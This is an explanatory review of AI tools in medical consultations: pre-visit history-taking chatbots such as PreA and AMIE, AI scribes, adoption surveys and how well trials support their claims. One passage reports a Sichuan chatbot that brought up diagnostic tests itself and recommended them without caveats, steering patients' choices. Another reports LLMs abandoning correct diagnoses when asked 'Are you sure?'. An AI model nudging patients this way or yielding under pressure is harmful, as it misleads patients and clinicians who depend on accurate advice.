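# AI in the medical consultation: history taking, shared decisions and visit notes, and the risks to privacy and trust

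## What AI does before, during and after a medical consultation

In a medical consultation, a patient and a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other health professional) work out what is wrong with the patient and what to do about it. Clinics increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to question the patient beforehand, provide explanations and information about risks while the patient and clinician choose a treatment, and draft the written record. Most of the newer tools run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and can hold a conversation, summarise and write.

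### An ordinary visit

A 58-year-old woman with a painful knee books an appointment with her general practitioner (GP, or family doctor). Doctors call the reason she gives when booking, knee pain, the chief complaint, and the practice uses it to decide how soon she should come and whom she should see. Someone then has to take her history: when the pain began, what makes it worse, which illnesses she has had, which medicines she takes and what she is afraid it might be. When a nurse, a form or a chatbot collects this before the clinician sees her, the step is called pre-visit history taking, or intake. Many practices skip it, so the doctor starts with only the chief complaint.

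During the consultation, the doctor asks more questions, examines the knee and forms a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Osteoarthritis, in which the joint's cartilage wears down, might come first, followed by torn cartilage or gout. The examination rules out some conditions, and a blood test or scan may rule out others.

The next step is to choose a treatment. For osteoarthritis she could try exercises, anti-inflammatory tablets, an injection into the joint or, if the damage is bad enough, an operation. This is a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that the best choice depends on how the patient weighs the outcomes. Someone who dreads surgery may reasonably choose differently from someone who badly wants to go hill walking again. Doctors have a procedure for such decisions, called shared decision-making. *A Relational Framework for Artificial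 Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) describes how patient and professional recognise that there is a decision to make, compare the reasonable options, discuss the consequences that matter and agree on a plan that fits the patient's informed preferences. They may use a decision aid, which is a leaflet or program that sets out the benefits and harms of each option for one particular choice.

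Primary care doctors have to fit all this into a routine appointment, which lasts on average about 12 minutes in Germany, 13 in the United Kingdom and 22 in the United States, according to *Ärztinnen und Ärzte in der Grundversorgung*, an analysis for the Swiss health ministry (Dorn, 2026).

When the patient leaves, the doctor still has to write the visit note, which records the complaint, history, findings, diagnosis and plan. The note goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that also holds test results and prescriptions, and the visit formally ends when the doctor signs it. Carrying out the plan then involves issuing prescriptions and sending referral letters. Shemtob (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Primary Care*, describes how typing during the conversation can weaken a GP's rapport with the patient, while writing afterwards means running late with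 three more people waiting. The Commonwealth Fund, an American health research foundation, cites an estimate that US primary care physicians would need three hours a day to meet their documentation requirements.

### Where the software comes in

AI tools attach to this sequence at three points.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the patient before the visit | The patient's typed or spoken answers, sometimes earlier records | A summary of the history, sometimes with possible diagnoses or a level of urgency | The patient, who knows the facts, and the clinician, who goes over them in the room |
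| Informing the choice of treatment | The diagnosis, test results, the patient's age and other illnesses, ideally the patient's stated preferences | Estimates of risk, a comparison of options, explanations in plain language | The clinician, against outside evidence and the patient's own account |
| Drafting the note | A recording of the consultation | A draft note, often letters as well | The clinician who signs it |

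The middle row covers several kinds of software. A predictive model might estimate this patient's chance of needing a second operation within ten years, while an LLM might explain that estimate in a paragraph she can follow. Di Palma and colleagues want the clinician to check what data went into the tool, whether its developers built it for this purpose, which patients they tested it on, what it left out, and whether the result agrees with the history and the examination.

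An ambient AI scribe is software that records the consultation and drafts the note from it. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scribes from older dictation programs because they capture the patient's speech as well as the doctor's. The clinician should then review, edit and sign the draft. NHS England, which runs England's health service, reminded GPs in June 2025 that liability for a scribe rests with the individual user or the practice. The review is easy to neglect because people tend to check a machine's output less than they should, which researchers call automation bias, and a long run of accurate drafts encourages this.

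AI scribes have begun to help with clinical decisions as well as notes, so buyers who expect only note-taking may also be getting advice. Among the current scribe users who told Derksen and colleagues what they used the software for, 9% described help with clinical decisions, such as suggesting diagnoses or cross-checking a management plan. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) reports that Heidi, a scribe company, has announced an add-on that analyses the summary of a consultation and makes recommendations from it.

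### How an LLM writes, and how an error travels

An LLM produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model uses its instructions, the transcript and the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It selects one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in huge amounts of existing text, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. This method works well, but no step in it compares the finished sentence with what the patient said. For example, "No history of stomach ulcer" is common in notes about painful joints, so a model may well write it, as smoothly as it would a true statement, when nobody asked about ulcers.

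A hallucination is content in the summary that nothing in the conversation or record supports. An omission is something clinically relevant that the patient said but the summary leaves out. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Developers can lower the error rate by making the model work from a transcript or trusted references. Checks on its answers also have to come from outside the model, because asking it to reconsider can make it less accurate. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten LLMs on written cases in which researchers followed each diagnosis with "Are you sure?" and gave no new information. Overall accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

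Suppose the woman with the knee problem once had a bleeding stomach ulcer. She tells the intake chatbot, but its summary omits the ulcer. The doctor, short of time, reads the summary and does not ask again. A program that compares treatments uses the same history and lists anti-inflammatory tablets as a reasonable option, although these can cause dangerous bleeding in people who have had ulcers. She chooses the tablets. Nobody mentions the ulcer during the consultation, so the scribe's draft note, though faithful to the conversation, omits it too. The doctor signs the note, and the next clinician to open the record finds a signed history with no mention of an ulcer.

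Only the first tool made a mistake. Each later step was accurate given what it received, so checking the note against the recording would not have revealed the error. The three documents agree because the later two repeat the first, so their agreement doesn't show that the information is correct. A single wrong word can also start a chain like this. Derksen and colleagues mention clinicians' reports of scribes that mistook "did" for "did not". They also worry that doctors who no longer write their own notes may lose a chance to notice such a gap, because writing a note is partly how they think a case through.

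### How many clinicians use these tools

In the widest comparison, the Commonwealth Fund surveyed 10,895 primary care physicians in ten countries between March and September 2025. In Dorn's analysis, 51% of doctors in New Zealand used AI, 43% in Canada, 42% in the Netherlands and 38% in the United States. The share was 29 to 30% in Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, 19% in France, and 16% in Switzerland and Germany. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, gives somewhat higher figures from the same survey, 55% for New Zealand and 46% for Canada. The exact ranking deserves little weight because only 363 doctors responded in New Zealand, a response rate below 10%, and France's response rate was under 6%.

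Those figures cover AI of any kind, and two other surveys are reasonably consistent with them. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports that 28% of 2,108 UK GPs did so in 2025. In Germany, a survey by the digital industry association Bitkom (2025) and a doctors' association found that 18% of hospital doctors used AI, including software for reading scans.

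Figures for particular tasks are scarcer but more useful. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers US physicians of all specialties. Its headline figure of over 80% using AI includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers; 72% named at least one use. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, surveyed 1,004 UK GPs and found that 52% used generative AI (LLMs and similar systems) in their clinical work, up from 20% in early 2024. For Canada, the College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* cites a national survey of physicians. The table gives each figure as a share of all respondents.

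| Country and date | AI for visit notes | AI for diagnosis or treatment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Jan–Feb 2026 | 28% (notes, charts or billing codes) | 17% (help with diagnosis) | American Medical Association |
| United Kingdom, Jan 2026 | 21% (notes during the visit) | 14% (diagnosis), 14% (treatment options) | Blease and colleagues |
| Canada, 2026 | 28% (scribes) | no figure | College of Family Physicians of Canada |
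| Australia, May 2026 | 19% (scribes, GPs only) | no figure | The Medical Republic |

Pre-visit questioning is absent from the table because none of these surveys gives a separate figure for it.

Some estimates of scribe use are much higher, mostly because of differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 UK GPs were using a scribe in the autumn of 2025, but they recruited through a market research company, and their sample was younger and more male than the profession. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 UK GPs only weeks earlier, found 14%. That survey recruited through the same doctors' website as Blease and colleagues, so the rise from 14% to 21% in five months is probably a better guide to the trend than comparing either figure with the 40%.

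In Australia, *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) reports a poll by the GPs' professional college in which use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. The college asked about scribes "in your general practice", which a doctor could take to include a colleague's use. The Medical Republic's figure of 19% is narrower, covering only doctors who personally use a scribe for consulting.

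### What the different kinds of study can show

Drafting the visit note appears to have been tested in the most trials. Helping patients and doctors choose a treatment has probably been tested in the fewest, at least if we count only trials that measured whether the choice improved. Di Palma and colleagues analysed 21 sources, only a minority of which directly measured the quality of the shared decision; many looked at accuracy, ease of use or opinions. Merlo, Sparacino and colleagues (2026) also included 21 studies in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*. Sixteen were one-off surveys or interviews, and one was a small randomised trial. In 13 of the 21, people commented on the idea of AI without a working tool. The ranking is rough because neither group counted trials separately for each task.

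Di Palma and colleagues describe a randomised trial of two AI scribes with 238 outpatient physicians. In such a trial, chance decides who gets the tool and who carries on as before. With enough participants the groups are otherwise alike, so a clear difference between them at the end is good evidence that the tool caused it. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes, but the other showed no statistically significant reduction, meaning that any difference could have been due to chance. A good result for one product is therefore weak evidence for its competitor. The trial also found occasional inaccuracies serious enough to matter clinically, which a study of time alone would have missed.

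In a crossover trial, every participant experiences both conditions, usually in random order. For example, a doctor might spend a month with the AI scribe and a month without it. Each doctor is compared with themselves, so the trial needs fewer doctors. The weakness is carry-over, because a doctor who has learned to say examination findings aloud for the recording may keep doing so after the scribe is gone. The month without the scribe would then not reflect their usual practice.

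Before-and-after studies, which take the same measurement before and after a tool is introduced, are cheaper and much more common. In one that Wisbey reports, the share of 186 clinicians reporting burden fell from 52% to 39% after a month with a scribe. The scribe may well have caused the drop, but without a comparison group researchers can't separate its effect from those of novelty, a quieter month or enthusiasts volunteering first. Over longer periods, clinicians' views of their workload can also shift for other reasons. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, the share of primary care doctors unhappy with their administrative workload fell by 20 to 28 percentage points in Canada, Australia and New Zealand between 2022 and 2025. Researchers studying a scribe over those years could easily attribute part of that fall to it.

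Evaluations of large rollouts often rest on users' own reports. Canada Health Infoway, a publicly funded digital health body, enrolled 12,019 clinicians in an AI scribe programme, and nearly 70% of those who answered the evaluators' surveys reported less administrative burden. That figure may overstate the benefit, because clinicians who had stopped using the software had less reason to answer.

In a simulated consultation, an actor plays a patient from a script, or the AI system works through a written case. The researchers know the right answer in advance, can give every system and every doctor the same patient, and can include a heart attack without endangering anyone. Such a study shows how a tool performs under test conditions, but real patients forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes mention chest pain only as they are leaving. Only a study in working clinics can show how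 well the tool works with them.

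## Taking a patient's history before the visit

Much of the evidence from working clinics comes from studies of two LLM intake tools. PreA ("preassessment") is a Chinese chatbot that patients use on a phone while they wait to see a hospital specialist. Tao, Zhou and colleagues compared it with usual care in a randomised trial (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system from Google. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues studied it at a Boston clinic, where patients chatted with it from a computer in the days before an appointment (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Their study had no comparison group.

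### How the conversation runs

An AI intake looks like an ordinary text chat to the patient. The chatbot asks what the problem is, follows up on the answers, shows the patient a summary to correct, and sends a report to the clinician. AMIE divides this process into five phases, each with its own instructions to the model.

In the first phase, intake, AMIE greets the patient, collects basic details such as age, and asks for the chief complaint. The woman with the painful knee might type that it has hurt since the summer and hurts more on stairs.

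AMIE then takes the history, choosing each question to fill gaps in what it knows rather than following a fixed list. It keeps working notes that the patient doesn't see, containing a summary of the case so far, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the facts still missing and a draft plan. If osteoarthritis and gout are both possible diagnoses, for example, it makes sense to ask whether the pain came on overnight and left the joint hot and swollen, because that is typical of gout.

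In the third phase, diagnostic validation, AMIE asks the questions that would best distinguish between the remaining possible diagnoses. It then summarizes its understanding for the patient and invites corrections. If the summary omits the woman's old stomach ulcer, she can add it then, provided she notices the omission.

AMIE then gives its assessment, a tentatively worded list of possible diagnoses. If the patient asks, it also suggests next steps to raise with the doctor. In the final wrap-up phase, the patient can keep asking questions for as long as she likes, and AMIE sometimes revises its assessment in response. Afterwards it writes a summary, which goes to the clinician with the full transcript.

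PreA does much the same in less time. Its developers aimed for eight to ten exchanges because the hospitals were busy, and patients in the trial took about three and a half minutes. PreA's report gives the history, one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests and treatments. Doctors spent an average of 15 seconds reading it.

### How thorough the questions are

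Older intake tools work like forms, with multiple-choice questions that depend on earlier answers. People seem to prefer a conversation. In *Virtual conversational agents versus online forms*, Welch (2022) had 206 people complete the same health assessment with a chatbot and with an online form, and 70% preferred the chatbot although it took longer. But a chatbot that people like can still miss information, and how much it misses depends heavily on how the developer has set up the model.

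*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, 2026) tested AI history taking with 66 written cases played by six volunteers. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, took the histories in four set-ups, with brief or detailed instructions and with or without hidden reasoning before each question. The volunteers also went through the cases with a commercial multiple-choice tool used in Japan. Doctors then checked what share of the relevant facts in each case the questions had covered.

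| Set-up | All relevant facts | Past illnesses | Family history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, with reasoning | 72% | 93% | 98% |
| Detailed instructions, no reasoning | 60% | 36% | 7% |
| Brief instructions, with reasoning | 61% | 54% | 59% |
| Brief instructions, no reasoning | 54% | 46% | 21% |
| Multiple-choice tool | 51% | 95% | 4% |

With brief instructions and no reasoning, the LLM was not significantly better than the multiple-choice tool overall. For past illnesses, such as the stomach ulcer, the multiple-choice tool scored higher than all four LLM set-ups, though only slightly higher than the best of them. Without reasoning, the model tended to keep asking about current symptoms, and because the researchers ended every chat after 15 exchanges, it often never reached the later topics. The percentages are a poor guide to today's commercial products, which mostly use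 far larger models. Still, all four LLM set-ups used the same model, so a buyer learns little from the model's name and more from asking which questions the tool puts to every patient and what happens when the conversation runs long.

Human interviewers miss things too. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports on 16 interviews with simulated patients, in which clinicians left 50% of the items on an evaluation form unclear or unaddressed, compared with 22% for an LLM. The test was very small. One clinician also drew out information without asking a question, which a count of questions would miss. The clinician remarked that the patient could not fight their way out of the numbness, and the patient disclosed more than they had in answer to the previous question. Almost every message from the LLM contained a question.

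### Voice, staff help and local training

Typing suits a crowded waiting room and leaves an exact transcript. Speaking is easier for patients who type slowly or have trouble reading, although the software may mishear them. PreA accepts both text and speech, while AMIE accepts only text. Doctors who watched AMIE's chats noticed that older patients often needed a long time, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had many medicines and illnesses to report. Neither study compared text with speech, so a clinic has to choose based on what it knows about its patients.

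There is good evidence on whether patients need staff to help them use PreA. Tao and colleagues gave one group of patients a medical assistant to guide them and left another group to use it alone. The chats took about the same time (3.48 and 3.51 minutes), and the consultations that followed were almost equally short. So most patients probably don't need help, at least if they are used to a smartphone. The trial admitted only people who could communicate by mobile phone, and PreA looked much like WeChat, the messaging app that Chinese hospitals already use for registration and payment.

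Developers also have to adapt a general-purpose model to local conditions. PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its developers could fine-tune the model, or train it further, on recordings of local consultations, or they could use co-design, in which a tool's future users help shape its instructions. From 11 provinces, 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses looked for weaknesses in PreA, and the developers revised it in response.

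Before the trial, Tao and colleagues compared the co-designed chatbot with a copy that they had also fine-tuned on 515 recorded consultations. Both versions questioned 300 virtual patients and wrote reports, which experts scored from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had written them. The fine-tuned copy did worse on history taking (3.86 against 4.56) and much worse on diagnosis (2.47 against 4.67) and on choosing tests (2.21 against 4.23). It offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 39%. It did worse because the recorded consultations were short, averaging between about 1.5 and 4 minutes depending on the province, and it learned the hurried doctors' shortcuts and unfriendly tone.

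The size of that gap is somewhat suspect, because the experts came from the same panels whose scores had guided PreA's development, and the virtual patients came from the same batch that the developers had used to refine it. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) treats the result as a hypothesis to test. He points out that it is evidence only against training on raw local recordings, and training on carefully selected dialogues might work well.

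### The PreA trial

The trial ran from February to April 2025 in 24 medical disciplines at two teaching hospitals in western China. Patients there often see a hospital specialist without seeing a family doctor first, so the specialist may know nothing about them. Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 2,138 people, mostly patients but also some relatives who spoke for them, to use PreA alone, to use it with an assistant, or not to use it. Their analysis included 2,069 of them, who saw 111 specialists. Just before each consultation, the specialist read PreA's report on the patient's phone. For the control group, the specialist got a report with only the patient's age and sex.

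| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes | PreA platform and hospital records |
| Ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 | Patients and relatives |
| Doctor's attentiveness (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.36 | Patients and relatives |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.41 | Patients and relatives |
| Help with coordinating care (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 | Specialists |

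All five differences were statistically significant. Consultations became 29% shorter on average, and they were shorter in both hospitals and across age groups, incomes and levels of education. The reduction in length is the most trustworthy result in the trial because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The ratings are weaker evidence. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, and some may have given higher marks because they got extra attention or because the tool was new. Specialists could not tell whether a patient had used PreA alone or with help, but they could tell a full report from one that gave only age and sex. As Basu points out, almost any structured report would beat that. The specialists' rating rose by two points on a five-point scale, which Tao and colleagues describe as a 113% increase. Patients' rating of communication rose by about half a point.

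Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for colleagues who did not take part. The researchers matched 80 pairs of doctors by specialty, shift, age group, sex and rank, but the participating doctors were not chosen at random, and quicker or keener doctors may have been more likely to join. The difference might also have been larger if all of the participating doctors' patients had used PreA, since at most two-thirds did. Both groups' patients waited about 34 minutes.

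In a sample of 576 cases, PreA's report agreed with the doctor's own note on the history in 66%, on the diagnosis in 67% and on the suggested tests in 71%. The two disagreed outright in only 3% to 6%. In most of the remaining cases, roughly a quarter to a third of the total, the doctor had written nothing to compare with the report. Where a comparison was possible, the two agreed more than 90% of the time. However, the doctors had read PreA's report before writing their notes, so the two were not independent opinions. Experts also rated the quality of PreA's reports much higher than that of the doctors' notes (4.73 against 2.93 for the history), but that comparison included cases in which the note was blank.

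Tao and colleagues tested whether doctors were simply adopting what PreA wrote. They took 876 notes from all three groups and trained a program to distinguish the notes of PreA patients from those of other patients. If doctors had been copying, the PreA patients' notes should have shared features that the program could detect, but it did no better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly either.

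This is mildly reassuring, but as Basu argues, failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than watching which suggestions doctors accept, change or reject. The trial's design also made copying difficult, because the report was on the patient's phone and doctors could not paste it into the record. Doctors may behave differently in a clinic whose intake tool writes directly into the EHR.

More importantly, the trial did not measure whether patients were better off. It did not check diagnoses against an independent standard, or count return visits, missed illnesses or harm. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, supplied computing resources and technical support, and PreA's owners are discussing commercial licences. These commercial interests make an independent repeat of the trial more valuable, though they are no reason to dismiss its results.

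### How much time an intake tool saves

With PreA, each consultation was 1.27 minutes shorter, but the doctor spent 0.18 minutes longer reading the report (0.25 minutes, compared with 0.07 for a report with only age and sex). The net saving is therefore 1.09 minutes per patient, or about 27 minutes over 25 patients.

Each patient spends 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, or 88 minutes for all 25, and then gets 1.27 minutes less with the doctor. The burden was probably small in these hospitals, since patients were already sitting in a waiting room for half an hour. It would be larger for someone who has to find a computer, log in and type at home. Basu is concerned about fairness. If poorer clinics rely on such tools most, their patients will do more of the work and spend less time with a doctor, while better-off patients' visits stay the same.

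The 29% saving can't be assumed to hold for a 13-minute appointment with a British GP. The Chinese specialists had under five minutes and no prior information about the patient, whereas a GP usually has the patient's record and may have known the patient for years. A shorter visit also isn't always better. A GP might reasonably use the saved minutes to examine the patient properly or explain the treatment, and the appointment would then be no shorter.

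The calculation also leaves out the price of the software, the time staff spend getting patients started and any time spent correcting the report. Above all, it assumes that all 25 patients use the tool.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues ran a feasibility study between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, to find out whether patients could safely chat with AMIE before a visit. Of 114 patients who started, 100 completed a chat, up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them then saw a clinician.

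A supervising doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if they saw a danger to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI or a risk of clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor had to stop a chat, but on three occasions one added something, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. *The Lancet* has since published the study, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. A few days later, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

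No stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 300 stops a year in a service handling 10,000 intakes a year. The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint, people whose main language was not English, and anyone without a laptop, desktop or similar device, since the supervision did not work on a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but the participants were mostly younger.

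Despite careful screening, two patients who were meant to be excluded used the chatbot. During the chat, one turned out to have a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern, neither of which matched the reason recorded at booking. A clinic that wants to keep certain patients away from a chatbot therefore can't rely only on the recorded reason.

To judge AMIE's diagnoses, three doctors reviewed each patient's record eight weeks later and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, among its first seven possibilities in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among its first three in 75%, and in first place in 56%. This accuracy is good for a list that a doctor will go through with the patient, but it would be poor for a patient acting alone, because the top suggestion was wrong nearly half the time.

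These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, and the treating clinician had been sent AMIE's list. Accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases, but it was still high in the 46 where a test had confirmed the diagnosis. Patients and doctors should also ignore how confident the system seems, because its confidence rose as each conversation went on, whether or not it was getting closer to the right diagnosis.

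Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient, open the record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Without an examination, AMIE had more possibilities to rule out, which probably led it to propose more tests.

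The weakest part of the process was getting the summary to the clinician. Clinicians returned a survey for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those (27%) they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's EHR, so research staff emailed each transcript. Some clinicians received it outside their preparation time and reviewed the same patient twice. In the 44 surveys where clinicians had read the transcript or summary, they called it helpful in 75% and said in 57% that it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the visit. In interviews, clinicians compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they now spent less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them.

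None of this shows that AMIE improves or shortens a visit. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026), Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam of Google acknowledge that the study can't quantify AMIE's benefit without a control group, and they plan larger controlled studies. AMIE as tested is unlikely to have saved the clinic time, because one doctor had to watch as each patient typed so that another could read the result.

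### What happens when patients prepare on their own

Google has since tested a related tool in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The tool is a chatbot in a health app that helps people prepare for an appointment. It asks about the problem, explains what is likely to happen at the visit, suggests questions for the doctor and writes a summary. The control group used the same LLM with minimal instructions, which is roughly like using an ordinary chatbot. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 US adults.

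Clinicians who did not know about the study's design judged 67% of the structured version's completed sessions comprehensive at every step, compared with 51% for the plain chatbot, with no significant difference in safety. Among users who answered a survey, 74% of those who used the structured version felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57% of those who used the plain chatbot. Since both groups used the same model, the difference came from the instructions, which fits Thawinwisan's results. Comprehensiveness scores were lowest for gathering the patient's background, which Tan and colleagues had deliberately kept short. They note that a tool meant to give doctors a patient's history would need to ask more.

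Only 59 people reported back after seeing a clinician, too few to show whether the appointments went better. Patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversation had no significant correlation, so a high patient satisfaction score is no evidence that a tool takes a good history.

The study also showed how many people drop out when nobody encourages them. Of 5,960 people who enrolled, 1,656 started a chat, and 42% of the conversations in the analysis ended before the user finished. In Boston, where a doctor was watching and patients received $25 to $50, 88% of those who started the chat completed it.

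Uptake was even lower in an experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered patients a chatbot when they booked online, on average about a day before the visit. Patients used it before only 17% of the visits for which it was offered. At that uptake, PreA's saving over 25 patients would fall from 27 minutes to about five.

### Whether the chatbot should also suggest diagnoses and tests

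PreA and AMIE both suggested diagnoses as well as collecting the history. These suggestions can alert a hurried doctor to a possibility they had not considered. Of the 111 specialists in the PreA trial, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named the suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features, slightly more than named the history. But the suggestions can also lead the doctor to settle on the wrong diagnosis before the patient has spoken, so PreA gives the evidence for and against each suggested diagnosis.

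Suggestions also affect patients, and the best evidence of how comes from the Sichuan experiment. Its chatbot discussed symptoms and gave general medical information but sent no report to the doctor. Chen and colleagues analysed 11,666 visits to doctors who saw patients both with and without access to the chatbot. Access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Most patients with access never opened the chatbot, so the estimated effect on those who did was much larger, a fall of 27 points for prescriptions and a rise of 16 points for tests.

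A possible reason appears in the chat logs. When the chatbot mentioned a test, it recommended it without any warning 95% of the time, compared with 8% for antibiotics. It usually brought up both subjects itself. For example, patients mentioned tests in 9% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58% of its replies. Chen and colleagues think developers make their models cautious about medicines partly to avoid being sued, whereas an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing.

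Whether the patients benefited is unclear. Chinese hospitals overprescribe, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but others may have been needed. Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although only 13% of patients answered the survey. Doctors agreed that these patients followed advice less, but found that they described their symptoms more clearly. PreA's patients, however, were more satisfied than the control group, possibly because PreA's suggestions also went to the doctor, so doctor and patient started the visit with the same information. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

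A cleaner test would give some doctors only the patient's history and others the history plus a diagnosis. Researchers at Cornell University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong have registered such a trial in specialist clinics in China, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026). Patients answer questions on a tablet, and the doctor then receives nothing from the AI, a summary of the history, or a complete draft note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. The researchers record whether the doctor uses, edits or discards the draft, how long the consultation takes, and whether an expert agrees with the final diagnosis. This would directly measure doctors' reliance on AI, which the PreA researchers could only infer from the notes. The trial was due to end in April 2026, but its registry entry shows no results. With only about 50 visits planned for each group,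 it will probably detect only large differences.

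## Checking the history and catching urgent symptoms

An intake summary can look complete and still leave out the reason the patient came. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) separates mistakes in the questioning from mistakes in the summary because they need different corrections. If the chatbot never asked the woman with the painful knee about stomach ulcers, a better summary would not help her.

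### How a machine-taken history goes wrong

Most failures become visible when someone compares the transcript with the summary.

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tool never asks | The transcript has no question on the subject | A fixed list of subjects to cover with every patient |
| The patient does not say | The question is there, but the answer is vague, partial or missing | A simpler follow-up question, and an invitation to mention other concerns |
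| The summary drops it | The fact is in the transcript but not in the summary | The patient checks the summary, and the clinician can open the answers behind it |
| The summary changes its meaning | The fact is in both, but the wording means something different | The summary keeps the patient's own words and any uncertainty |
| An urgent answer waits | Staff saw the answer long after the patient gave it | The tool alerts staff at once |

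If a patient keeps quiet about a worry, it may not appear in either document. Sorin and Klang cite interviews with 40 patients with complex needs and 17 primary care doctors, which identified short visits, differing priorities and embarrassment as obstacles. A chatbot can help by asking what else is troubling the patient before it goes into detail about the first symptom. It can also let the patient say that they would rather tell the doctor something in person, without saying what it is.

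*A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (Li, Tauseef and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 patients at a walk-in clinic in the Toronto area. Each patient typed answers to a fixed questionnaire, a GPT-4 chatbot or a clinician posing as a chatbot, all working from the same 15 questions. The chatbot followed up 8 of 37 unsatisfactory first answers, while the clinicians followed up 22 of 41. The chatbot was weakest with unclear answers, such as "Yes, the pill" to a question about medicines. It followed up 1 of 20 of these, while the clinicians followed up 9 of 15.

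The chatbot got satisfactory answers to 88% of the questions, compared with 92% for the clinicians and 80% for the questionnaire, so its tendency not to follow up mattered less than one might expect. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one may well do better. A buyer can check by giving vague answers to a demonstration version.

The closest figure Sorin and Klang found for dropped facts comes from a study of 100 emergency department notes, in which GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information in 47% of cases. GPT-4 was summarising notes clinicians had already written, so the figure does not measure how often AI omits facts at intake. Asking patients to check the summary should catch some omissions, provided their corrections reach the clinician.

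Changes of meaning are harder to notice because the summary still mentions the topic. In Sorin and Klang's example, a patient says "I think this is anxiety" and the summary reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety." A doctor who reads the patient's guess as an established cause may not look for a heart or thyroid problem. A summary can also give an exact start date when the patient was unsure, or record that the patient denied a symptom nobody asked about.

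### When an answer can't wait

Suppose a patient tells the chatbot about a rash and, several questions later, mentions that she has been short of breath since the morning. Together, these can be signs of a severe allergic reaction. If the chatbot finishes its questions about the rash, writes a summary and waits for her to approve it, the doctor may learn about her breathing too late.

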